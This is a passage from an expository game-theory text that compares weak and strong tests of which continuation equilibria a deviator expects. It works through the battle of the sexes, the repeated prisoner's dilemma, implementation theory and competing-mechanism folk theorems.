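The weak test uses $\min V$ in place of $\max V$. If the players play the same second-stage equilibrium whatever happened before, a deviator also gets $v$, so the condition is $u\ge d$, which lies between the two tests.

Since $v$ is at most $\max V$, any plan that passes the strong test also satisfies $u\ge d$. The players must therefore play an equilibrium of the first game, just as they would if they ignored history. But they must also satisfy

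$$u-d\;\ge\;\max V-v,$$

which means that the immediate loss from deviating has to be at least as large as the improvement a deviator could hope for later. This makes the strong test harsher than ignoring history. The three conditions coincide only when $V$ has a single member.

In the three-action game played twice, $\min V$ is 3/4 and $\max V$ is 3. A plan passes a test if following it yields at least as high a payoff as deviating does under that test.

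| Plan | Follow the plan | Deviate: worst continuation (weak test) | Deviate: same continuation | Deviate: best continuation (strong test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC, then EE | 7 | 5.75 | 8 | 8 |
| DD, then DD | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 |
| DD, then EE | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 3 |
| EE, then DD | 4 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 |
| EE, then EE | 6 | 0.75 | 3 | 3 |

All five plans pass the weak test, but the strong test removes both the best plan in the table and the worst. CC already fails when the players ignore history. DD followed by DD fails only the strong test, because a player who departs from D gets 0 instead of 1 but might then be rewarded with EE, for a total of 3 instead of 2.

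### Games in which nothing passes

An equilibrium that ignores history always exists in a finite sequence of finite games, because the players can choose an equilibrium of each game in advance and play it regardless. Ismail uses this construction to prove that credible equilibrium, a concept stricter than subgame perfection, always exists. The strong test comes with no such guarantee. (The non-existence results below are direct calculations from the definition, not published theorems.)

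Suppose two players each press one of two buttons. The buttons don't affect anyone's payoff, but both players see which ones were pressed. They then play a battle of the sexes, in which two people want to go out together but prefer different events.

| | Player 2: concert | Player 2: match |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: concert** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: match** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The pure equilibria pay (2, 1) and (1, 2), and a mixed one pays each player 2/3. Pressing the other button carries no direct penalty, so $u=d=0$ and the strong test requires $v\ge 2$ for both players. Their payoffs never total more than 3, so no plan passes. Letting a coin toss choose the event gives each player only 1.5. Randomizing over the buttons doesn't help, because a player who deliberately presses one of them could still hope for 2.

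Without the buttons, all three equilibria of the battle of the sexes would survive, because no later play could reward a deviator. Adding the buttons eliminates all three, even though pressing one has no direct effect on payoffs. If only player 1 has buttons, only player 1 must get a payoff of 2, so the concert is the only outcome that survives.

A small penalty for deviating does not solve the problem. Suppose pressing one of each player's two buttons lowers that player's payoff by $c$, and the plan is for both players to press the other. Each player must then expect at least $2-c$ in the battle of the sexes. The coin toss is enough if $c$ is at least 1/2, and without a coin $c$ must be at least 1.

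The difficulty arises because the players prefer different equilibria of the second game. If one equilibrium of that game is best for everyone, as EE is in the three-action game, the players can pass the strong test by playing any equilibrium of the first game and then the one they all prefer in the second.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The folk theorem provides so many continuation equilibria in a repeated game that players' favorites differ a great deal. One example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with every subgame-perfect equilibrium counted as a possible continuation.

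Player 1's highest equilibrium payoff is 8/3, and the players can reach it with public random draws whenever δ is at least 1/3. Player 2 starts by cooperating while player 1 defects. After each such round, a draw moves them to permanent mutual cooperation with probability (1 − δ)/(2δ), and otherwise they repeat the same actions. If either player deviates, both defect forever. At the start, player 1's expected average payoff is 8/3 and player 2's is 0, which player 2 cannot improve by defecting. With the roles reversed, player 2 gets 8/3.

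Under the strong test, nobody can cooperate in the first round, because a player who defected instead would gain 1 immediately and could still hope for the best equilibrium afterward. Both players must therefore defect. A player who departs from this by cooperating loses 1 in that round and can then hope for 8/3 on average, so the plan has to promise each player an average from round two onward of at least

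$$v\;\ge\;\frac83-\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

At δ = 0.9, the required payoff is about 2.56 per player, or 5.11 in total. But the two players' average payoffs never sum to more than 4, so no equilibrium meets the requirement. As δ approaches 1, the required payoff rises toward 8/3 per player.

This argument works for δ above 3/5. For less patient players, we can apply the test to later rounds as well, which leaves only defection in every round, with a payoff of 0. But a player could then cooperate once, lose 1, and hope for 8/3 from then on, which is an improvement whenever δ is above 3/11. Permanent defection therefore fails too, and no equilibrium passes the strong test when δ is at least 1/3. Below 1/3, permanent defection passes because it is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, so a player who deviates has no better continuation to hope for.

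### Which continuations should count

The deviator in this example hopes for an equilibrium that itself fails the strong test because it involves cooperation. If such equilibria are poor predictions, the deviator seems to have little reason to expect one. One could therefore require a deviation to fail only in the continuation equilibria that pass the test.

This requirement makes no difference to the game with the buttons, because nothing follows the battle of the sexes and all its equilibria pass. In longer games it can make a large difference. Suppose the three-action game is played 101 times. If every subgame-perfect equilibrium counts, a player who deviates in the first round can hope for at least 471 in the remaining 100 rounds. One such equilibrium starts with four rounds of EE, continues with nineteen of the five-round blocks that favor that player, and ends with EE. A player who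 deviates from a first-round equilibrium loses at most 3 in that round, so the plan would have to give each player at least 468 from round two onward. That adds up to 936, but the two players could not get more than 800 between them even by playing CC every time, so no plan passes.

If we count only continuations that pass the test, playing EE in every round survives. By backward induction, the players must then play a stage-game equilibrium in every round, and none of these gives a player more than 3. Playing EE throughout gives each player the most a deviator could get.

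An infinitely repeated game has no last round to start from, so the definition becomes circular. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ at least 1/3, a list of acceptable equilibria would be the same after every history, because the remaining game is always the same. Every continuation of a listed equilibrium would also be on the list. An equilibrium belongs on it exactly when no deviation would pay, even if the deviation were followed by the listed equilibrium that is best for the deviator.

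No list satisfies the definition, as we can see from permanent cooperation backed by the threat of permanent defection. Suppose this equilibrium is on the list. Then a defector gets 3 now and can hope for at least 2 in every later round, so it shouldn't be on the list. Now suppose it is not on the list. Then the list can contain only permanent defection, because in any other equilibrium a player who was supposed to cooperate could defect and hope for an equally good future. But then a defector can expect only 0 afterward, so permanent cooperation passes the test and should be on the list.

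If we require only that everything on the list pass, the list could contain permanent defection alone and leave out cooperation, which would also pass.

Joseph Greenberg's 1990 theory of social situations includes a circular definition of this kind, the optimistic stable standard of behavior. It specifies the acceptable paths from each point in a game. A path is acceptable exactly when no player can move to a point that has an acceptable path they prefer. *Optimistic stability in games of perfect information* proves that such standards exist for a special class of games without chance moves, in which players always know everything that has happened. The class includes bargaining games in which players discount the future and choose from a finite set of offers at each stage.

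### The case for the strong test

The argument for the strong test has three premises:

- Nothing in the game determines which equilibrium will follow a deviation.
- A player who is thinking of deviating may therefore hope for the best one.
- A prediction should not depend on the players' happening to expect the equilibrium that supports it.

The first premise is true of the payoffs, but people also form expectations from custom and from what they have said to each other. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) note in *Implementation Theory* that behavior in experiments depends even on seemingly irrelevant details, such as how the strategies are labeled. If two people always go to the concert, or have agreed to, they may have good reason to expect it even though the payoffs don't favor it, but the strong test ignores such customs and agreements.

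Players can rely less on an agreement about what to do after a deviation, because one of them has just broken the agreement. Catonini (2019), in *Self-enforcing agreements and forward induction reasoning*, argues that a player who deviates often shows confidence that the others will not respond by coordinating on a bad equilibrium. People who keep informal agreements often fear that a breach would end coordination altogether, not that everyone would move smoothly to a worse equilibrium.

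The second premise replaces one extreme expectation with another. A plan passes the weak test if *some* belief about the continuation would deter each player from deviating, and the strong test if *every* belief would. Given the payoffs, a player need not expect the worst equilibrium, but also cannot be certain of the best one. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025) treats the two attitudes symmetrically when it studies groups that consider breaking away from an arrangement. A "prudent" group expects the worst reaction from outsiders, and an "optimistic" group expects the best. Under one restriction on preferences, the group's expectations make no difference.

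Economists who study competing sellers often assume that if a seller switches to a new kind of auction and several equilibria among the buyers could follow, the buyers will play the one that is best for that seller. *On Competing Mechanisms under Exclusive Competition* (Attar, Campioni and Piaser, 2018) traces this practice to a 1993 paper by Preston McAfee. Economists call an equilibrium strongly robust if no seller can gain by deviating even under this assumption.

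### When a deviator has reason to hope

Optimism can have a better basis than convention, because the deviation itself may reveal what the deviator plans to do. Osborne (1990) makes this argument in *Signaling, Forward Induction, and Stability in Finitely Repeated Games*, using a game like the three-action game without C. (Dropping C from the last round changes nothing, because a mix of mostly E and a little D pays more against every action.)

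Suppose the plan is DD followed by DD, for a total of 2, and player 1 plays E in the first round. Player 1 gets 0 in that round and can come out ahead only if both play E in the next. Player 2 can work this out, so should expect E and play E too. Player 1 then gets a total of 3, which is more than the planned 2. The same reasoning undermines CC followed by EE. A player who switches to E in the first round gets 5 and can beat the planned total of 7 only if EE follows. Forward induction is the name for this kind of reasoning, which infers a player's future play from what they have already given up.

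In longer repetitions of two-action coordination games, Osborne also considers paths on which the players always play a pure stage-game equilibrium. The paths that survive this reasoning use the worse equilibrium only a limited number of times, however long the game lasts. But the argument is much weaker when players have more than two actions or disagree about which outcome is best.

Disagreement is what made the strong test fail in the game with the buttons, and forward induction runs into a similar problem there. Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992), in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, study a battle of the sexes with equilibrium payoffs (5, 1) and (1, 5). Before it begins, player 1 can destroy 2 units of player 1's own payoff. Their argument goes as follows:

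1. If player 1 destroys 2 and then aims for player 2's favorite equilibrium, player 1 ends up with at most −1. Aiming for it without destroying anything pays at least 0.
2. Player 2 therefore concludes that a player 1 who destroys 2 will aim for (5, 1), and goes along with it. This guarantees player 1 a payoff of 3.
3. Since player 1 could have had 3, it makes no sense for player 1 to destroy nothing and then aim for (1, 5), which pays only 1. So player 2 expects player 1 to aim for (5, 1) in that case too.

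Player 1 gets 5 without destroying anything. But if player 2 can also destroy some payoff after seeing player 1's choice, the payoffs become (1, 5). When both players can signal, the first player's signal is no longer convincing. Forward induction may justify one player in expecting the continuation equilibrium that is best for them, but the strong test assumes that every player can expect this at once.

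A deviation can also be ambiguous. In an example from Catonini, a firm considers entering a market, and the existing firm threatens to respond with a low price. After entry there are two pure equilibria, in which one firm charges 40 and the other 56, and each firm earns more in the one where its rival charges 56. In a mixed equilibrium, the entrant earns something in between. If the cost of entry is so high that only the entrant's best equilibrium would cover it, entry shows that the entrant expects its rival to charge a high price and plans to charge a low one itself. The existing firm's best reply to a low price is a high one, so its threat is not believable, although subgame perfection allows it.

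If entry costs somewhat less, the newcomer would also recover that cost in the mixed equilibrium. Entry then no longer reveals which price the newcomer has in mind, so the existing firm could reasonably respond with 40. The strong test rejects the threat in both cases, because entry would be profitable in at least one equilibrium. Forward induction rejects the threat only in the first case, where it gives the existing firm a reason to back down.

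As for the third premise, a prediction that holds whatever the players expect is safer than one that doesn't. But in the game with the buttons, the two people will still press something and go somewhere. When no equilibrium passes the strong test, some outcome could still be stable among people with settled expectations, but we can't defend any prediction without saying something about what those expectations are.

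### Requiring every equilibrium to be good

Implementation theory has a similar debate over whether one good equilibrium is enough. In this branch of economics, a planner wants to reach an outcome that depends on facts only the participants know, such as their preferences. The planner chooses a mechanism, which specifies the messages that participants can send and the outcome that results from them. *Market tallies* (2026) defines two standards for mechanisms that are meant to produce immediate and efficient trade:

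- *Weak implementation*, also known as partial implementation, requires that in every situation some equilibrium achieves the goal.
- *Full implementation* requires that in every situation an equilibrium exists and all equilibria achieve the goal.

If the planner considers several outcomes equally good, full implementation often also requires each of them to be the outcome of some equilibrium, a requirement stated in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026).

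A mechanism described by Maskin and Sjostrom shows the difference. At least three participants know the relevant facts. The planner asks each to report those facts, acts on the consensus, and ignores a single dissenter. Because no one can change the outcome alone, it is an equilibrium for everyone to tell the truth, but also for everyone to tell the same lie. The mechanism therefore achieves only weak implementation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, warned that participants might end up in one of the bad equilibria.

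In *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026), a principal commits in advance to a mechanism for using an agent's messages. The best mechanism also has a bad equilibrium, in which the messages are uninformative and the principal does no better than with no information.

Eric Maskin found in 1977 that a goal can be fully implemented in Nash equilibrium only if it is monotonic, meaning that an optimal outcome must remain optimal when preferences change, as long as it does not fall relative to any alternative in anyone's ranking. With three or more participants, monotonicity and a condition called "no veto power" are together sufficient.

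Some goals cannot be fully implemented, for reasons that recall the battle of the sexes. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, examines a rule for settling disputes that maximizes the sum of the players' payoffs, with each player's payoffs scaled from 0 for no agreement to 1 for their best outcome. If two players want the same indivisible item, giving it to either one is optimal, so full implementation would require equilibria with payoffs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Player 1's strategy in the first equilibrium holds player 2 to 0, and player 2's strategy in the second holds player 1 to 0. If they play these two strategies against each other, both get nothing and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. This combination is therefore a bad equilibrium, so Peitler settles for weak implementation.

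A planner, unlike someone analyzing a given game, can change the rules. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, gives an example in which two agents each want to tell the truth if the other does and to lie if the other lies. Both telling the truth and both lying are therefore equilibria, and the planner prefers the truthful one. The planner can offer each agent an additional message that is better for the agent than lying, whatever the other agent does. Once lying is ruled out, telling the truth is better than the additional message, so only the truthful equilibrium remains.

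A mechanism that just asks the agents for their private information cannot do this. The revelation principle lets planners restrict attention to such simple mechanisms, but it guarantees only that the truthful equilibrium exists. Whitmeyer proves that planners can rely on the principle in every environment only if they judge each mechanism by its best equilibrium. However, with unrestricted payments and some further assumptions about payoffs and information, there is a simple mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful and gives the planner a payoff as close as desired to the original.

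A stricter equilibrium concept can also make full implementation easier by removing some bad equilibria. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that it may remove good ones too, although in practice it seems to help more often than it hurts. John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed in 1988 that multi-stage mechanisms can implement almost any goal in subgame-perfect equilibrium if the participants know all the relevant facts. But later work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, which *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reviews, found that if the goal is not monotonic, an arbitrarily small departure from common knowledge is enough to bring bad equilibria back.

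## Competing contract designers: one game under weak and strong tests

A planner who dislikes an equilibrium can change the rules, but a planner with rivals must also account for the rules they choose. Economists call these planners principals. In the standard model, several principals, such as sellers or employers, each publish a mechanism, which is a rule for choosing an action based on the messages the principal receives. Several agents, such as buyers or workers, see all the mechanisms and send private messages to the principals. Everyone's payoff can depend on all the principals' actions.

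In this two-stage game, the principals choose mechanisms and then the agents send messages. A principal who switches to a different mechanism has to guess how the agents will respond, and the agents may have several equilibrium responses. Unlike the programs in a program game, the mechanisms can't depend directly on one another, but the agents have seen every mechanism and can pass on what they know in their messages.

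### Why it isn't enough to ask for types

An agent's type is whatever the agent knows privately, such as how much a buyer would pay. A direct mechanism asks agents only for their types. The revelation principle lets a single planner consider only direct mechanisms. It fails with several principals because agents also know what rival principals have offered, and a principal may want to use that information. Peters (2014) writes in *Competing mechanisms* that an agent's type in a competitive setting depends on what the agent knows about the rest of the market.

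Asking agents to describe the rivals' mechanisms leads to a regress, because my mechanism depends on yours, which depends on mine, and so on. In 1999, Larry Epstein and Michael Peters constructed messages that can describe the whole regress, but they are very complicated.

A much simpler message is sometimes enough. Yamashita's *Recommendation Mechanisms and Mechanism Design with Multiple Principals, and Multiple Agents* gives an example with two retailers and two manufacturers. Each manufacturer makes one component of a product and knows half of what determines which model consumers want. The right model sells for 10, each component costs 1 to make, and no payment to a manufacturer can exceed 10. A retailer without competition would pay each manufacturer 1 and earn 8. If both retailers use direct mechanisms, this outcome can't last, because a rival could offer each manufacturer slightly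 more than 1 and take the business.

The first retailer can prevent this by also asking each manufacturer to report "normal" or "deviating". If both report "deviating", the retailer orders nothing and pays each of them 10. Otherwise it pays them 1 each for the right model. If the rival makes a better offer, the manufacturers can both report "deviating" to the first retailer and collect 10 each, which the rival can't beat. The rival then has no reason to make the offer, and the first retailer keeps its profit of 8.

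The arrangement passes only the weak test. After the rival makes its offer, both manufacturers accepting is also an equilibrium, since one who went back to the first retailer alone would get nothing. In that equilibrium, the rival earns almost 8. The first retailer is also at risk, because both manufacturers could report "deviating" when the rival had done nothing. Each would then get 10 at the first retailer's expense, and neither could gain by changing only their report.

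### A prisoner's dilemma with three agents

Suppose two principals face the prisoner's dilemma used throughout, in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each and a lone defector gets 3. Three agents see both mechanisms and don't care what the principals do. Each principal publishes this mechanism:

> Cooperate, unless at least two of the three agents report that the other principal has published a different mechanism. In that case, defect.

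If neither principal deviates and the agents report nothing, both cooperate. Now suppose principal 2 publishes "always defect" instead.

| Agents' reports to principal 1 | Principal 1 | Principal 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All three report the deviation | Defects | 0 |
| All three stay silent | Cooperates | 3 |

Both rows are continuation equilibria, and would be even if the agents cared about the result, because a single agent who acted differently would be outvoted. Cooperation therefore passes the weak test, because the first row makes the deviation unprofitable, but fails the strong test, because the second row makes it profitable. If principal 2 thinks all three agents will report with probability $p$ and all stay silent otherwise, deviating has an expected payoff of $3(1-p)$, so $p$ must be at least 1/3 to deter it.

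Mutual defection passes both tests. If both principals publish "always defect", a principal who switches to anything else still faces a defector and gets at most 0, whatever the agents say.

When the principals' agents are indifferent and have no private information or actions of their own, the principals can get only the payoffs of Nash equilibria of the game played once under the strong test. After a deviation, the agents might send the other principals the same messages as before, so an outcome passes only if no principal could gain by changing their own action alone. Any Nash equilibrium passes, because the principals can publish mechanisms that play it and ignore all messages. So the agents' reports expand the set of outcomes only under the weak test.

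The example does not require the agents to be indifferent, though their indifference hides a weakness in it. Suppose they are customers who benefit slightly when principal 1 cooperates. All three reporting the deviation is still an equilibrium. But staying silent is now at least as good for each agent whatever the others do, and better if the other two disagree. The threat works only because each agent is sure that the others will report.

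### Yamashita's folk theorem

Yamashita (2010), in *Mechanism Games With Multiple Principals and Three or More Agents*, extended this kind of majority voting to agents with private information. The theorem says that each principal has a threshold payoff, and that an allocation (a rule assigning actions to the agents' types) can arise in a pure-strategy sequential equilibrium if and only if

- it is incentive compatible, meaning that agents have no reason to misreport their types, and
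- it gives every principal an expected payoff of at least the threshold.

Sequential equilibrium, like subgame perfection, rules out plans that a player would not want to carry out, but it also applies when players have private information.

The proof uses recommendation mechanisms, which work as follows:

1. Each agent tells the principal their type and recommends a direct mechanism.
2. If all the agents, or all but one, recommend the same direct mechanism, the principal applies it to the reported types.
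3. Otherwise, the principal takes some fixed action.

On the equilibrium path, the agents recommend that each principal carry out its part of the intended allocation. If a principal deviates, they recommend that the others punish it. With at least three agents, no single agent can change the outcome by recommending something else, and the mechanism they recommend gives them no reason to lie about their types. The regress never starts because the agents only have to tell each principal what to do, without describing its rivals' mechanisms.

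The threshold for principal $j$ is

$$\min_{\gamma_{-j}}\ \max_{\gamma_j}\ \min_{c\in C(\gamma)} V_j(\gamma,c),$$

where $\gamma$ lists the mechanisms, $C(\gamma)$ is the set of continuation equilibria among the agents, and $V_j$ is principal $j$'s expected payoff. The others choose the mechanisms that are worst for $j$, then $j$ chooses the best reply, and then the agents play whichever equilibrium is worst for $j$. That last minimum is the weak test. In the prisoner's dilemma the threshold is 0. Yamashita does not allow mechanisms to randomize, so the theorem covers only two outcomes there, mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

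Peters and Troncoso Valverde (2012), in *A Folk Theorem for Competing Mechanisms*, object that the threshold is very hard to compute, because finding it requires knowing the agents' equilibria for every possible list of mechanisms. They conclude that the characterization is "nothing more than a restatement of the definition of equilibrium". By contrast, the minimax value of an ordinary game can be computed directly from the payoffs.

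Their own theorem uses a floor of that simpler kind. In a game with at least seven players who can all make commitments, any incentive-compatible allocation that gives each player at least what they could get against the worst punishment is an equilibrium outcome. If there is no private information, the floor is the ordinary minimax value when punishers can coordinate their randomizing, and the equilibrium payoffs are exactly the feasible ones that give each player at least that much.

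Private information makes punishing harder, since a player who has to help punish may want to lie about their type. Peters and Troncoso Valverde solve this by having all the players publish their types in encrypted form before anyone knows whether a player has deviated. Reading a type takes two keys, and its owner sends each key to three other players, so that two of them can outvote a single false report. The theorem therefore needs seven players, a sender and six receivers. By the time a punishment is necessary, the punishers have already revealed their types. Sequential rationality then puts essentially no limit on the punishments, much as subgame perfection puts none on programs that players submit in advance. However, the model assumes that a player's mechanism takes effect only if the others jointly agree to take part, and few actual markets work this way.

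### Robust and strongly robust equilibrium

Epstein and Peters also introduced an equilibrium concept that applies the strong test. *Strongly robust equilibrium and competing-mechanism games* (Han, 2007) developed it for games without private information. Han later defined it alongside a weaker concept, robust equilibrium, which lies between the two tests in strength.

To state the definitions, let $\gamma^*$ be the equilibrium mechanisms and $c^*(\gamma)$ the way the equilibrium has the agents communicate when the mechanisms are $\gamma$. Suppose principal $j$ deviates, so that the mechanisms become $\gamma'$. Split the agents' communication into $c_j$, the messages to the deviator, and $c_{-j}$, the messages to everyone else. For every principal $j$ and every deviation, the three concepts require the following:

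- *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium:* $V_j(\gamma^*,c^*(\gamma^*))\ge V_j(\gamma',c^*(\gamma'))$, where $c^*(\gamma')$ is one of the continuation equilibria in $C(\gamma')$.
- *Robust equilibrium:* $V_j(\gamma^*,c^*(\gamma^*))\ge V_j(\gamma',(c_j,c^*_{-j}(\gamma')))$ for every $c_j$ that forms a continuation equilibrium together with $c^*_{-j}(\gamma')$.
- *Strongly robust equilibrium:* $V_j(\gamma^*,c^*(\gamma^*))\ge V_j(\gamma',c)$ for every $c$ in $C(\gamma')$.

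Robust equilibrium thus applies the strong test to what the agents tell the deviator and the weak test to what they tell everyone else. In the example with three agents, this difference determines whether the principals can cooperate.

| Concept | Messages to the deviator | Messages to the other principal | Can the principals cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect Bayesian | As the equilibrium specifies | As the equilibrium specifies | Yes |
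| Robust | Any that form an equilibrium | As the equilibrium specifies | Yes |
| Strongly robust | Any that form an equilibrium | Any that form an equilibrium | No |

The threat in the example consists entirely of reports to the principal who did not deviate. Robust equilibrium takes those reports as given, so a principal expects 0 from deviating and has no reason to do it.

Han gives conditions under which robust equilibrium, the middle concept, coincides with one of the others. Robust and strongly robust equilibrium are the same if no principal cares about the other principals' actions and each agent's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one from each principal's action. The agents' messages to the other principals then don't affect the deviator. Without the condition on agents' payoffs, those messages could matter, because what an agent wants to tell one principal might depend on what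 the agents tell another. Robust and perfect Bayesian equilibrium are the same if each principal cares only about the *others'* actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a principal's payoff depends on both players' actions, so neither condition holds.

If agents' payoffs are sums in this way and there are at least three agents, the outcomes can be described using only incentive-compatible direct mechanisms. Han finds three sets of outcomes, each contained in the next:

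1. The smallest set comes from robust equilibria in which the agents' communication with the other principals can lead to only one result, both on the equilibrium path and after any deviation. These equilibria are also strongly robust. Under some conditions on the agents' information, an outcome belongs to this set exactly when it belongs to the next one and satisfies a version of Maskin's monotonicity condition.
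2. The middle set comes from robust equilibria in which what agents tell a principal never depends on the other principals' mechanisms. It equals the set of truthful equilibria of a simpler game, in which the principals can choose only direct mechanisms.
3. The largest set contains every robust equilibrium outcome. It consists of all lists of incentive-compatible direct mechanisms that give each principal at least the minimax value, calculated over such mechanisms.

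For the prisoner's dilemma with indifferent agents, the first two sets contain only the mutual defection payoff, but the third contains the whole four-sided region of individually rational payoffs. The folk theorem therefore depends on letting agents change what they tell one principal when another deviates.

The proof for the largest set uses a mechanism like the one in the example. The agents report their types and name any deviator, and the other principals punish whomever a majority names. To show that nobody can get less than the minimax value, Han lets a principal send a message to their own mechanism. A deviator can then publish a mechanism that lets them choose any incentive-compatible rule while the agents report their types. In the standard model, where only agents send messages, Han could not obtain the same description, because it is unclear which outcomes an arbitrary mechanism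 could produce.

When Han wrote, no one had described the full set of strongly robust outcomes either. But Han's 2007 paper shows that, if principals can contract on what the agents do, a strongly robust equilibrium in simple contracts also withstands deviations to complex mechanisms, however the agents respond. In their paper on exclusive competition, Attar and colleagues prove a similar result for agents with private information who each deal and communicate with only one principal. Applied economists often study markets as if sellers could use only direct mechanisms, and this result partly justifies doing so. An equilibrium found that way stays an equilibrium when sellers have more options, provided it is truthful and passes the strong test. But the method can miss other equilibria. In an example with two insurance companies and two customers, indirect mechanisms support a monopoly outcome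 that direct ones can't.

### When no equilibrium remains

When indifferent agents only send messages, at least one equilibrium always passes the strong test, because a principal can ignore messages. Ignoring messages doesn't help if the agents take actions of their own. In a version of the button game, the agents want only to go to the same event, and the mechanisms don't affect anyone's payoffs. Principal 1 gets 2 if the agents choose the concert and 1 if they choose the match, and principal 2 gets the reverse. Changing a mechanism now works like pressing the other button. The agents might respond by going to the deviator's favorite event, so no equilibrium passes the strong test.

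An equilibrium may not exist even under the weaker concepts. The middle set in Han's chain is never empty, but this again depends on the assumption that agents' payoffs are sums. Under that assumption, a rival's mechanism does not affect which of a principal's own mechanisms are incentive compatible. Roberson (2026) studies principals who design mechanisms for their own teams when what one team does affects the others. Each principal's set of incentive-compatible mechanisms then depends on what the others have offered and can change abruptly. There may then be no equilibrium, as in a classic example from Roger Myerson's 1982 work.

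### Szentes's critique

Balázs Szentes argued in a 2009 note that Yamashita's theorem admits too many outcomes because it forces the principals to delegate their decisions completely. Han and Xiong's *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (2022) explains the argument using a game of matching pennies between two principals, with three indifferent agents and no randomizing. Principal 1 wins if the coins match.

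Each principal's minimax value in pure strategies is 1, yet principal 1 gets −1 in one equilibrium. Both principals let agent 1 decide which side their coins will show, and agent 1 makes them differ. If principal 1 switches to any other mechanism that settles on an action, the agents see which side it will produce and agent 1 tells principal 2 to show the other, so principal 1 can't gain by switching.

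Szentes responds by letting a principal commit to less. The agents' messages would determine a set of actions, possibly all of them, and the principal would later choose one from that set. Szentes proves that with such contracts each principal gets at least the minimax value, and asks why a theorist should forbid contracts that principals would want to use.

In matching pennies, this floor cannot be met because each principal would have to get 1 but their payoffs add up to 0, so there is no pure-strategy equilibrium. If the principals can randomize, the minimax value equals the 0 that each can guarantee, and the disagreement over the right floor disappears. Han and Xiong mention this as a reply to the example but think the critique still matters. They find a case with two or more principals and one agent in which keeping options open leads to an equilibrium that everyone prefers to all the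 equilibria under full delegation.

The critique raises the minimum equilibrium payoff in some games, but the folk theorem still holds above that minimum. Han incorporates the critique by letting principals send messages to their own mechanisms, so they can keep any choice open.

### Telling one agent and not the others

A principal can also weaken a threat by giving the agents different information. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) studies mechanisms with private disclosures, in which a principal privately tells each agent something about how the mechanism will work. For example, an auctioneer might reveal the reserve price to only some bidders.

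In the main example, the state is low or high with equal probability. Agents 1 and 2 know the state, but agent 3 doesn't. All three agents get the same payoff, and principal 1 always loses what principal 2 gains.

| State | Principal 1 | Principal 2's payoff | Agents' payoff if principal 2 plays Left | Agents' payoff if principal 2 plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Up | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Low | Down | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
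| High | Up | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| High | Down | 5 | 1 | 8 |

To hold principal 2 to 5, principal 1 must play Up in the low state and Down in the high state, so it must learn the state from the agents. Standard mechanisms make this possible. Suppose principal 2 always plays Left. In the high state the agents would like principal 1 to play Up, but principal 1 can play Down whenever agents 1 and 2 disagree about the state, so neither can get Up by lying alone. They could get Up if both lied, and that would also be an equilibrium, so this threat passes only the weak test. Principal 2 can then get any payoff from 5 to 5.5 in equilibrium.

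Now let principal 2 choose at random, with Left somewhat more likely than Right, and privately tell agent 1 the result. The punishment falls apart for the following reasons:

1. If agent 1 learns in the low state that principal 2 will play Right, agent 1 wants principal 1 to play Down, which is also better for principal 2. If agent 1 learns in the high state that principal 2 will play Left, they both want Up. Principal 1 can hold principal 2 to 5 only by making sure that agent 1's messages have no effect.
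2. Agent 3 doesn't know the state, so principal 1 has to rely on agent 2.
3. Agent 2 knows only that Left is more likely and therefore prefers Up in both states. If Left has probability $p$, Up in the low state gives agent 2 an average of $1+7p$, and Down in the high state gives $8-7p$. With $p$ above 1/2, the first is more than 4.5 and the second is less. Agent 2 would therefore get principal 1 to play Up even in the high state, where it pays principal 2 6.

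Attar and colleagues prove that principal 2 can guarantee at least 5 + 1/6 in this way, whatever mechanism principal 1 uses and whichever equilibrium the agents play. The guarantee holds even if the principals can make their commitments depend on one another's, so the result also affects the folk theorems for conditional commitments when players have to learn the state from others. Disclosure doesn't help a defector in the prisoner's dilemma with indifferent agents, because those agents already know everything relevant and have no preferences that a disclosure could influence.

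*On Private Communication in Competing Mechanism Games* (Attar, Campioni and Piaser, 2017) gives an earlier example in which an entire folk theorem fails. The game starts with no private information, and the agents also take actions. Recommendation mechanisms support every outcome that is consistent with the agents' incentives and gives principal 2 at least −1. But principal 2 can do better than in any of these equilibria by privately telling one agent what it will do. This deviation leaves the agents with only one equilibrium, so all the original equilibria fail even the weak test.

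Private disclosures add outcomes as well as removing them. In the 2025 paper's second example, two principals want to coordinate their actions with the agents' types. One principal sends each agent a signal that is uninformative by itself but reveals the principal's decision when combined with the other agents' signals. The agents can then pass the decision on to the other principal without knowing it, which no standard mechanism makes possible. So neither the set of outcomes with disclosures nor the set without them contains the other.

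Attar and colleagues also prove a new revelation principle that covers both. Principals need only ask each agent for an extended type, which consists of the agent's own type and the signals received from the other principals. Agents report it truthfully in equilibrium, and further rounds of communication do not change the possible outcomes.

### When agents choose whom to deal with

Yamashita's theorem assumes that every agent communicates with every principal. In many markets, though, a buyer or worker deals with only one. *Competing Mechanisms and Folk Theorems* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples in which this restriction makes the minimax value a poor guide to the equilibrium payoffs, even though nobody has private information.

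In the first example, two agents each choose which of two principals to join. Principal 1 always gets 0. Principal 2 gets at most 10, and suffers a large loss if both agents join it or neither does. Suppose each principal's action can depend only on who joins. Whatever mechanism principal 1 publishes, principal 2 has a reply that leaves the agents with a single equilibrium, in which principal 2 gets 10, so its minimax value is 10.

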